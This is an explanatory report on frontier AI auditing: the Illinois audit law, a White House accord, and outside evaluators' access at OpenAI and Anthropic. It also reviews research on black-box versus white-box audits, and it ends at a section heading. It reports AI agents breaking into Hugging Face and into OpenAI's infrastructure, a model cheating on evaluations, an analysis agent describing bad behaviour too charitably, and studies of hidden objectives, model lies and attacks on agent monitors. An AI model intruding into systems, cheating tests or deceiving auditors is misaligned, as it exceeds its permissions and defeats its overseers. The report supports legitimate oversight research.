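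The companies defend the accord as what everyone could agree on. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

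Speed is the best argument for this approach. The six companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing, while the first audits under the Illinois law are due nearly 18 months after it was signed. Congress may take even longer. Trump opposes federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

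But the accord only gets auditors hired quickly. It sets no deadline for finishing the audits and does not require the reports to be published, so the first public audit report may still come from Illinois.

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, *Public Act 104-0538* (Illinois General Assembly), on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Another law firm dates the signing to the next day. The audit requirement had failed in two other states but met little resistance in Illinois, where the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

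The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that some duties, including the audit, start a year later. A company that grows large enough after that date has 90 days before its audit duty begins.

The audit requirement applies only to a "large frontier developer". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines this as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold is ten times the one in the EU AI Act. A start-up with a very capable model but little revenue would be exempt.

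The law also covers only extreme risks. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision. The law does not cover bias in a CV-screening tool, whatever model the tool runs on.

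DLA Piper calls this the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models, though the auditor checks the developer's compliance with Section 10 of the Act rather than the models themselves. That section requires developers to publish and follow a framework and to report on new models, and it prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not cover the duty to tell the state about serious incidents within 72 hours, which is in Section 15.

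Suppose a developer commits in its framework to add safeguards to any model that solves more than 60 of 100 hacking tasks. A new model solves 72. The auditor can check whether the company ran the test, recorded the score correctly and added the safeguards before release. If the company did not, the auditor must report the deviation, explain it and recommend improvements.

The auditor cannot fail the company for choosing 60 when 40 would have been safer. Section 10 requires the framework to describe how the developer sets its thresholds, but does not specify what they should be. Facebook's auditor under the Digital Services Act was in a similar position when it used Meta's own definition of a "timely" decision. The Illinois auditor has one way to go further, because its report must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls. A bold auditor could use that assessment to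 say the controls are weak even though the company follows them.

Illinois requires a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The auditor checks compliance with these duties along with the rest of Section 10. The EU AI Act is less clear here, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers models that a company is still testing.

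The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The Act does not require auditors to have a licence or accreditation, and does not require developers to change auditors after a few years. It also does not expressly stop a company from hiring a firm that helped design its controls, although the report must disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on the audit.

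### What the Illinois auditor may see

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted copies of everything the developer has published under the Act. This is more than the White House accord or the other two state laws offer. An auditor could ask for full test results, records of the decision to release a model, and internal staff messages about a failed test.

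The word "materials" leaves it unclear whether the auditor may use the model. The Act does not mention queries, weights, activations, fine-tuning or interviews with staff. A developer could argue that "materials" means documents and that a compliance audit needs nothing else. The auditor would then have what is called outside-the-box access in AI auditing, with no access to the model itself.

In some cases, the auditor has a good argument for model testing, because Section 10 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company has announced that its model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, the auditor may be unable to tell whether this is true unless it or someone else tests the model. The argument is weaker where the only question is whether the company published a document on time. It is also limited by an exception for false statements that the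 company made reasonably and in good faith, which are not breaches.

Developers may impose security measures to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. They can require auditors to read documents on the developer's premises and forbid them to copy documents, take them away or make notes. Some of these restrictions are sensible, since a leaked report on how a model could help build a weapon would be dangerous. But a ban on notes could seriously hamper a long audit, and the Act does not specify who decides whether a restriction goes too far.

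The Act's list of failures that can lead to a fine includes failing to have an audit performed "as required", but not refusing to hand over a particular document. To penalize such a refusal, the state's Attorney General would have to argue that an audit without that document was not the audit the law requires. Only the Attorney General can sue, so neither the auditor nor members of the public can sue for access.

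An auditor who is refused access can at least report it. The right of access is part of Section 10, so a company that withholds something necessary has deviated from the requirements the auditor is checking, and the report must describe any material deviation. The report must also explain the auditor's methods and the nature of the information it reviewed, which should show readers whether the auditor worked directly with a model. An employee who works on these risks and learns that the company hid test results from the auditor can also tell the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate.

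The Illinois fines are small for companies of this size. A first violation costs at most $1 million, or 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion. Under the AI Act, the same developer could be fined up to 3% of its turnover for refusing to give the European Commission access to a model. A company with something serious to hide might prefer to pay the Illinois fine, so the law depends mainly on companies wanting to avoid embarrassment.

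Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". It can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can ask for the report, but the developer is allowed to give them the same redacted version. The Act exempts any unredacted copies they hold from freedom of information requests, but it gives them no right to demand one, though a court might order disclosure in a lawsuit. The auditor could therefore be the only outsider who knows everything it found.

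### Federal access and the bills before Congress

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" to give the federal government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose how the framework operates. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the government's testers see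 or what would make a model fail.

Three proposals in Congress would give government evaluation a clearer legal basis, but none had become law by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator, much like the Illinois auditor, may have no outside threshold to apply. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas the White House accord lets a company release a model even if its auditor hasn't finished.

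The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the New York Federal Reserve does with banks. A permanent team could watch a company develop a model and would not rely on the company for fees. The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties without being instructed to, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so the Illinois audits would begin first even if Congress passed the draft immediately.

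None of the three would override stronger state laws. Illinois will let developers follow certain federal rules on incident reporting and catastrophic risk instead of the state's, but only if the federal rules require independent third-party audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. The White House accord almost certainly would not qualify, because it requires nothing. A federal system that relied only on government evaluators might not qualify either. Developers would then have to admit government evaluators and also hire an auditor to comply with Illinois law.

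## How much access have outside evaluators of frontier models been given?

No American law entitles an outside auditor to a frontier developer's materials before 2028, and the EU's Code of Practice provides only for "appropriate" access for evaluators. In 2025 and 2026, evaluators therefore negotiated their access with each company. Two evaluating organisations had less than a week with a new model. By October 2026, six people from a third organisation had workspace at Anthropic and could use nearly everything available to the company's own risk team.

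That organisation is METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models and was once part of the Alignment Research Center. Many of the most detailed public accounts of access come from METR. The Center recommended to NTIA that evaluators have as much access as someone who had stolen the model, and most of the terms below fall well short of that.

| Evaluation | Time | Model and its reasoning | Documents and data | Who could edit the report? |
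|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Less than a week | Claude Sonnet 4.5, before release | – | – |
| METR, 2025 | – | GPT-5, before release, with its reasoning | OpenAI's answers to a checklist | METR removed some details in a review before publication |
| METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | Four-week window | Internal models, with their chains of thought | Non-public evidence about control of AI agents | Each company approved the use of its non-public evidence |
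| METR at OpenAI, August 2026 | Six days on site | No queries to the main model; raw reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts | Agents' messages; talks with nine researchers | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | – | None; a review of a document | Internal version of the company's risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact; it redacted nothing |
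| METR on automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | – | – | Private version of the risk report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and did |

### Tests before release

Evaluators want access to a model before its release partly because the released version is harder to measure. Charnock and colleagues explain that its safeguards can hide what the model can do, and that query limits can leave too few results for firm statistical conclusions. After release, the public also has access to any dangerous capability the tests might have found.

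According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic gave Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both teams had little time to design new tests, so they probably had to rely on ones they had already built.

OpenAI worked with a larger group of evaluators on its o3 model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. The names alone do not show how long each evaluator had with the model or what it could see.

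METR's evaluation of GPT-5 covered the model's reasoning as well as its answers. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of that reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, and also found many instances of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident in the results.

The public could not read all of those answers. Sato, who works at METR, said it had redacted details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone.

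### Reviews of a company's own safety case

Since 2025, METR has also reviewed reports in which Anthropic argues that the risks from its models are low. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

Such a review can change the company's report. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, from 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text along the lines of the second. It promised a further review if the final wording differed in ways that affected its opinions. METR therefore had to judge the original argument and check that Anthropic made the changes.

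Later that spring, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a broader exercise, the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the danger that AI agents inside these companies might act against them. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models and wrote a private report for each company, which then approved what non-public evidence could appear in the public report. All four companies gave METR access to these models voluntarily.

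### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms the two organisations agreed on 29 July. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not trigger compulsory reporting under California's SB 53, which defines "critical safety incidents" narrowly.

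The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for two days each time, which brought the total to six. The agreement limited them to seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
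- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

The first six closely resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations a day before the agreement. OpenAI added the seventh. The agreement left out three other topics METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

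The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so it excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Fortune (2026) says the period began on 7 July. The agreement went back to 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The public therefore learned a great deal about what the agents did in one week, but METR gave no information about whether OpenAI could prevent a repetition.

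The investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but could not rerun the main model with different instructions to test what had caused the agents' behavior. They also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request it.

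On the first two visits, the evaluators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They were then invited for a third visit, which brought the total to about 1,300. All the transcripts included the models' raw chains of thought. METR says the return visits led it to expand and revise its report significantly.

They also checked how complete the final set of transcripts was by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' main message board and looking for the action behind each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

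The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models, though METR took no payment. OpenAI raised the limit on how much text they could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute.

Even so, three people could not read such long transcripts in six days. They delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, which had taken part in the incident. METR found errors in the agents' work and thought the agents sometimes described bad behaviour too charitably. It saw no case of the model lying to the investigators, but was not confident it would have noticed one.

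OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and main terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It let METR publish no more than thirty raw extracts from the models' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to the company had contained more than a hundred. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. METR said OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

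OpenAI published its own account on the same day. METR had not seen it beforehand, and confirming its claims was outside the agreed scope.

### Anthropic's risk report and the evidence the public could not see

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. It also claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

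Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback.

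Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. The withheld examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

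Someone who read only Anthropic's public report would therefore have thought better of its monitoring than the reviewers did. Their review corrects that impression without revealing the examples, which is a useful role for an auditor with confidential access. But it offers little assurance about dangers that the company's own tests may have missed, because the reviewers ran no tests themselves.

Two weeks later, METR published a deeper examination of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company had shared a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

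The public cannot check much of the reasoning behind that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

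In this case, giving the evaluator more access did not give the public better evidence. The October reviewers read only one document, but nothing in their review was redacted. The November team saw far more but could publish only a minority of its best evidence. METR adds that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations. Another expert might read it differently, but outsiders cannot see it.

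### Attempts to standardise access

Two METR reviews of the same Anthropic report, published 16 days apart, drew on very different amounts of evidence. A common standard would make such differences easier to see. Charnock and colleagues point out that it could also save companies and evaluators from negotiating every term each time.

AEF-1, a 2025 standard by Stosz and colleagues, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", but object that it does not specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access.

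It makes sense to match access to the question, but this lets a company that controls the questions keep access low. At OpenAI, transcripts were probably enough to establish what the agents did and in what order. The investigators would have needed to run the main model to find out whether the agents would have caused worse harm in other circumstances, but the agreement excluded that question. The same limited access could therefore meet the AEF-1 wording for the agreed scope but not for a wider one.

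Charnock and colleagues' own scale, AL1 to AL3, grades what an evaluator receives. Brundage and colleagues instead grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** was the peak of practice when they wrote in January 2026. They recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader assessment of risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
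- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

The OpenAI investigation shows that AAL-4 is far from current practice. An AAL-4 auditor would need a way to prove that the transcripts were unredacted, whereas METR had OpenAI's attestation that they were and noticed nothing to suggest otherwise.

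Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when its main assumptions no longer hold. The October review of Anthropic would be a good candidate for this, because its reassurance depended largely on what July's models could not do. METR had published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, a month before the review appeared.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

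On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team. It also gave them company hardware and a place to work, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. METR agreed to its October review before this announcement, under older terms that included a veto.

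The best argument for embedding evaluators is that they can follow up on what they find. The OpenAI investigators discovered gaps in their data and had to wait for another invitation to fill them. A team inside the company could ask for the missing data the next day. It could also compare a written safety policy with what staff do, and notice a problem that nobody had thought to put in a report.

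In each of two shorter stays, outside evaluators found new weaknesses that a reviewer with only a risk report would have struggled to find. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own agents. In October, it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research.

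The main drawback may be less independence. METR says that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. During the OpenAI investigation, it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It disclosed that this worry affected its judgement calls on drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator who works at the company every day has more access to lose, so it could face more pressure to avoid a dispute.

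Embedding also leaves scrutiny to very few people. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators, who have deep access, with a large body of outside auditors, who have less access but more independence. Six people from one organisation are likely to share some methods and blind spots. Outside auditors could compensate by testing the released model in ways the embedded team had not considered, but they could not check that team's findings about the company's internal systems.

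Companies have security concerns as well. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and METR has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. An organisation trusted by several leading developers is also an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive.

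Companies can manage some of these risks by issuing accounts that expire, giving each evaluator only the information the work requires, and logging which files evaluators open. But the logs can reveal what the evaluators suspect. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises, and requiring a waiting period before people move between developers and auditors in either direction.

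None of these precautions would give embedded evaluators a right to stay. Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily, and embedding will depend on such invitations unless a law like the draft SAFE AI Act replaces them.

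## How much access does a good audit need?

The access an auditor needs depends on the question they are trying to answer. To find out how often a CV-screening tool selects women, an auditor mostly needs a large enough sample of the tool's decisions. To rule out a hidden ability, or to check that the company isn't cheating, the auditor has to look inside the model and at the company's records. Researchers broadly accept this, but they disagree about how much auditors can learn from queries alone, and experiments have only begun to measure it.

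### The argument that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues argue first that queries miss too much. Nobody can submit every possible CV, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and faults outside those guesses go undetected. A backdoor is an extreme case, because the auditor would have to guess its trigger. A system can therefore have faults even when an audit finds none.

Auditors who can only query a system also have difficulty studying its parts separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter that blocks the question. The difference matters because someone who stole a copy of the model could run it without the filter.

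Auditors who see only inputs and outputs also struggle to explain why a system fails. They can change one part of an input and see how the output changes, but this often fails to identify the cause. Asking a language model to explain itself is unreliable too. Without knowing the cause, the developer can do little more than train the model on the examples that went wrong, which may leave the underlying fault in place.

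The second premise is that access to a model's internals allows better tests. Gradients show which small changes to an input would push the model furthest towards a bad answer, so the auditor doesn't have to try changes at random. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on an open model, then trying the resulting attacks on the closed ones. These attacks often look like gibberish, which a human tester would be unlikely to type.

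Auditors can also find some failures more easily by altering a model's activations directly than by using text. Fine-tuning on only a few examples is sometimes enough to bring out a model's hidden abilities.

Internal access can even provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If the auditor can only query the chatbot, the most they can do is collect conversations in which it doesn't pander. Access to the model's activations also lets them test whether anything inside the model distinguishes users who have said they are conservative from those who have said they are liberal. If nothing seems to, the chatbot is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to that difference, though the tools for this test are still imperfect and could miss information the model uses.

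The third premise concerns documents and data. Developers can spend weeks or months finding settings that work for fine-tuning, and an auditor who receives those settings can start testing much sooner. Internal test results show what the company has already tested. By examining training data, auditors can find harmful material that others have missed, such as the child-abuse content that researchers found in widely used datasets.

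Casper and colleagues conclude that audits meant to provide more scrutiny need more access, and that readers cannot interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had. They also warn that a poor audit can do harm by creating unwarranted trust in a system. Their evidence comes mostly from research on individual techniques. It shows that auditors could find more with deeper access, but not how much more they would find in a typical audit.

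### What half a million hiring records revealed

An audit in Barcelona shows the value of records from real use. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) describes how the audit firm Eticas examined hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. The agency's staff use a commercial platform called TalentClue to search for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. The auditors had about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

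Overall results for men and women did not differ significantly. For jobs with mid-range salaries, however, the impact ratio for women at the shortlisting stage was 0.786, just below the American rule of thumb of 0.8. The records included no one aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. An auditor who only sent invented CVs to the platform would probably have missed both patterns.

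An audit of a single year's data could also have been misleading, because the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

But the auditors could not tell from the records what caused the gaps. TalentClue's matching method was secret from the agency and the auditors, and nobody had recorded which candidates its searches left out. The agency's staff also chose search terms and shortlists without written criteria. The software, the staff or both could have caused the gaps. The records lacked candidates' skills and qualifications, so the auditors could not check whether these accounted for some of the gaps.

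White-box access to the platform would have helped explain its rankings, but not the staff's choices. To explain those choices, the auditors would have needed interviews or better notes.

### The argument for queries as a minimum

Cen and Alur prioritize queries because queries produce evidence about the particular model a company uses. Training data and training methods provide less conclusive evidence.

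Facebook's News Feed illustrates how far knowing a system's training method can help an auditor. Around 2017, one of its formulas gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts which attracted angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the formula could have questioned it early, but would have needed the system's outputs to measure its effect.

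Queries also let an auditor use the same test on tools with different internal designs, and run it before a tool goes on sale. They reveal fewer of the company's secrets, too.

To decide when an auditor needs more, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. They express a legal requirement as a function *g* and say that a model *f* complies if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. Suppose a rule says that a hiring tool may select women at a rate no more than two percentage points below men's. Then:

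*g*(*f*) = (men's selection rate − women's selection rate) − 0.02

The auditor starts with a presumption, for example that the tool complies, decides how much risk of wrongly rejecting that presumption is acceptable, and then works out what evidence the test needs.

An auditor might measure selection rates of 20% for men and 15% for women. With 100 applications from each group, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) in the five-point gap is about 5.4 points. The auditor cannot confidently say that the true gap exceeds two points, so a tool presumed to comply would pass. With 1,000 applications from each group, the standard error falls to about 1.7 points, and the auditor could reject the presumption at the usual 5% level with the same selection rates.

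A company benefits from handing over as little data as possible if the law presumes that its tool complies, but has a reason to hand over more if it must prove compliance. New York's hiring law calls for statistically significant results without specifying which presumption applies. Cen and Alur point out that a statistically significant result can reject a presumption but never confirm one, so a fair tool might never produce the result the rules seem to require.

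They see no clear need for anything beyond queries and a realistic set of applicants when auditing compliance with a rule about selection rates. Answering questions about the developer's intentions, or about why one applicant failed, requires more access.

The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur focus mainly on testing a stated rule, while Casper and colleagues focus on finding faults that nobody has thought to write a rule about. They do differ on how much access should be normal. Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, partly because auditors cannot design a new procedure for every system. Casper and colleagues fear that if black-box audits become the norm, regulators will find it hard to ask for more later. Cen and Alur's approach suits a hiring audit that measures selection rates but is much less suited to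 ruling out a dangerous ability in a frontier model.

### Measuring access, data and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues, who include Cen, tested how much each resource helps. They simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network that learns from examples with known answers and then has to judge new ones. They varied three things:

- **Access.** The probe first saw only the model's output. It then also received raw scores or word probabilities, followed by the activations of the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output.
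- **Data.** This was the number of queries or transcripts available to the probe.
- **Computing power.** They measured this by the number of parameters in the probe, meaning the values it can adjust as it learns.

They ran every combination 64 times, with different random choices, on three audit tasks.

**Fairness gaps.** The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers that each took five numbers describing a person and answered yes or no. One number showed which of two groups the person belonged to. The probe had between 4 and 100 queries to estimate the difference between the two groups' rates of "yes" answers. The researchers scored it by its average error.

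A larger probe reduced the error by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries. Among reasonably large probes, more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points, while deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3. The small effect of deeper access makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and the probe already had access to outputs.

**Manipulated answers.** The second task used 1,500 similar classifiers and a dishonest developer. When the auditor asked about one person, the developer sometimes returned the model's response for someone else. It chose the most similar person who had received the opposite answer with about the same confidence. The probe had to distinguish honest responses from manipulated ones.

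The researchers scored this task by AUROC, which is the chance that the probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power it had. On average, access to the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. More queries improved AUROC up to about 100 per model.

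Cheating was much easier to detect in a separate test where the developer chose the most similar person with the opposite answer but did not match the model's confidence. Detection from the raw score alone was nearly perfect.

In the third task, a probe had to detect lies by four openly available language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first received a hidden instruction either to answer honestly or to deceive. A user then asked it whether a statement was true. The probe had access to the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

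Here, the hidden layer nearest the output helped most, adding 0.13 to the AUROC on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts.

### How one resource can replace another

Goyal and colleagues use "level curves" to show which combinations of resources work equally well. A level curve connects points of equal audit quality, much as a contour line on a map connects points of equal height. If the same curve passes through a point with little data and deep access and another with a lot of data and shallow access, an auditor can make up for shallower access with more data, or for less data with deeper access.

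These are the average AUROC scores for the largest probe on the lie-detection task:

| Model | Transcripts | Reply text only | With word probabilities | With one hidden layer as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100 | 0.614 | 0.691 | 0.849 |
| Mistral | 180 | 0.651 | 0.753 | **0.884** |
| Mistral | 3,000 | 0.798 | **0.883** | 0.961 |
| Average of all four | 100 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.924 |
| Average of all four | 3,000 | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.981 |

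The two scores in bold are nearly equal. On the Mistral model, a probe given 180 transcripts and one hidden layer performed about as well as one given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. A company that refused to reveal any activations could in principle have compensated by supplying 2,820 more transcripts.

On average across the four models, more transcripts did not make up for the lack of a hidden layer in the probe. A probe without one scored 0.904 with 3,000 transcripts, while a probe with one scored 0.924 with only 100. Results also varied by model. When smaller probes with plenty of data saw only the reply text, they scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's. A regulator that set its access rules after testing one model could therefore require too little access to another.

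The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen before. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On two of the models, they did no better than guessing at detecting one new kind, in which a model gave a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question because the user had stated a harmful purpose. Probes with hidden-layer access tended to get slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies when trained on more data, perhaps because they learned the details of one kind too closely. This is a serious problem for safety audits because an auditor may not know in advance how a model would deceive people.

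### What the simulations leave out

The probes had help that a real auditor would lack. In the fairness task, for example, each probe was trained on 1,155 classifiers whose gaps the researchers already knew. An auditor examining one company's CV tool has no such collection. But a human expert can notice something strange and change the test, while the probes could use only the queries that the researchers chose beforehand.

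The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs. The third used full-sized language models but trained the probes on only one kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues warn that the three tasks do not represent all audits, and that other methods might achieve more with the same resources.

The experiments also did not test the strongest parts of Casper and colleagues' case, which are using gradients to search for attacks, fine-tuning the audited model, and reading training data and internal documents. The finding that access brings diminishing returns therefore applies only to seeing more layers of activations. An auditor who has activations might still gain a lot from these other kinds of access.

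### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran an earlier experiment that came closer to a full investigation, an "auditing game" with a language model that had a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, auditors with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

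This supports the case for deeper access, because the auditors had to find a problem without knowing what it was. But a contest between a few teams is a small sample, and a team's skill or luck can affect the result. The successful auditors also had both the weights and the training data, so the result alone does not show which mattered more. If the data revealed the objective, a regulator might learn more by demanding training records than by demanding weights.

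Later work on the related problem of detecting deception has produced less dramatic results. Goyal and colleagues cite a comparison by Avi Parrack and two co-authors in which white-box detectors only slightly outperformed black-box ones. They also cite the dataset used in their own lie-detection task, whose creators found that existing detectors consistently fail on some kinds of lie. Neither study repeated the auditing game, and spotting a lie in a transcript is a narrower task than discovering a model's objective. Together with the drop from 0.99 to 0.67, these results suggest that an auditor with white-box access can still miss a lot.

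### When the company knows it is being audited

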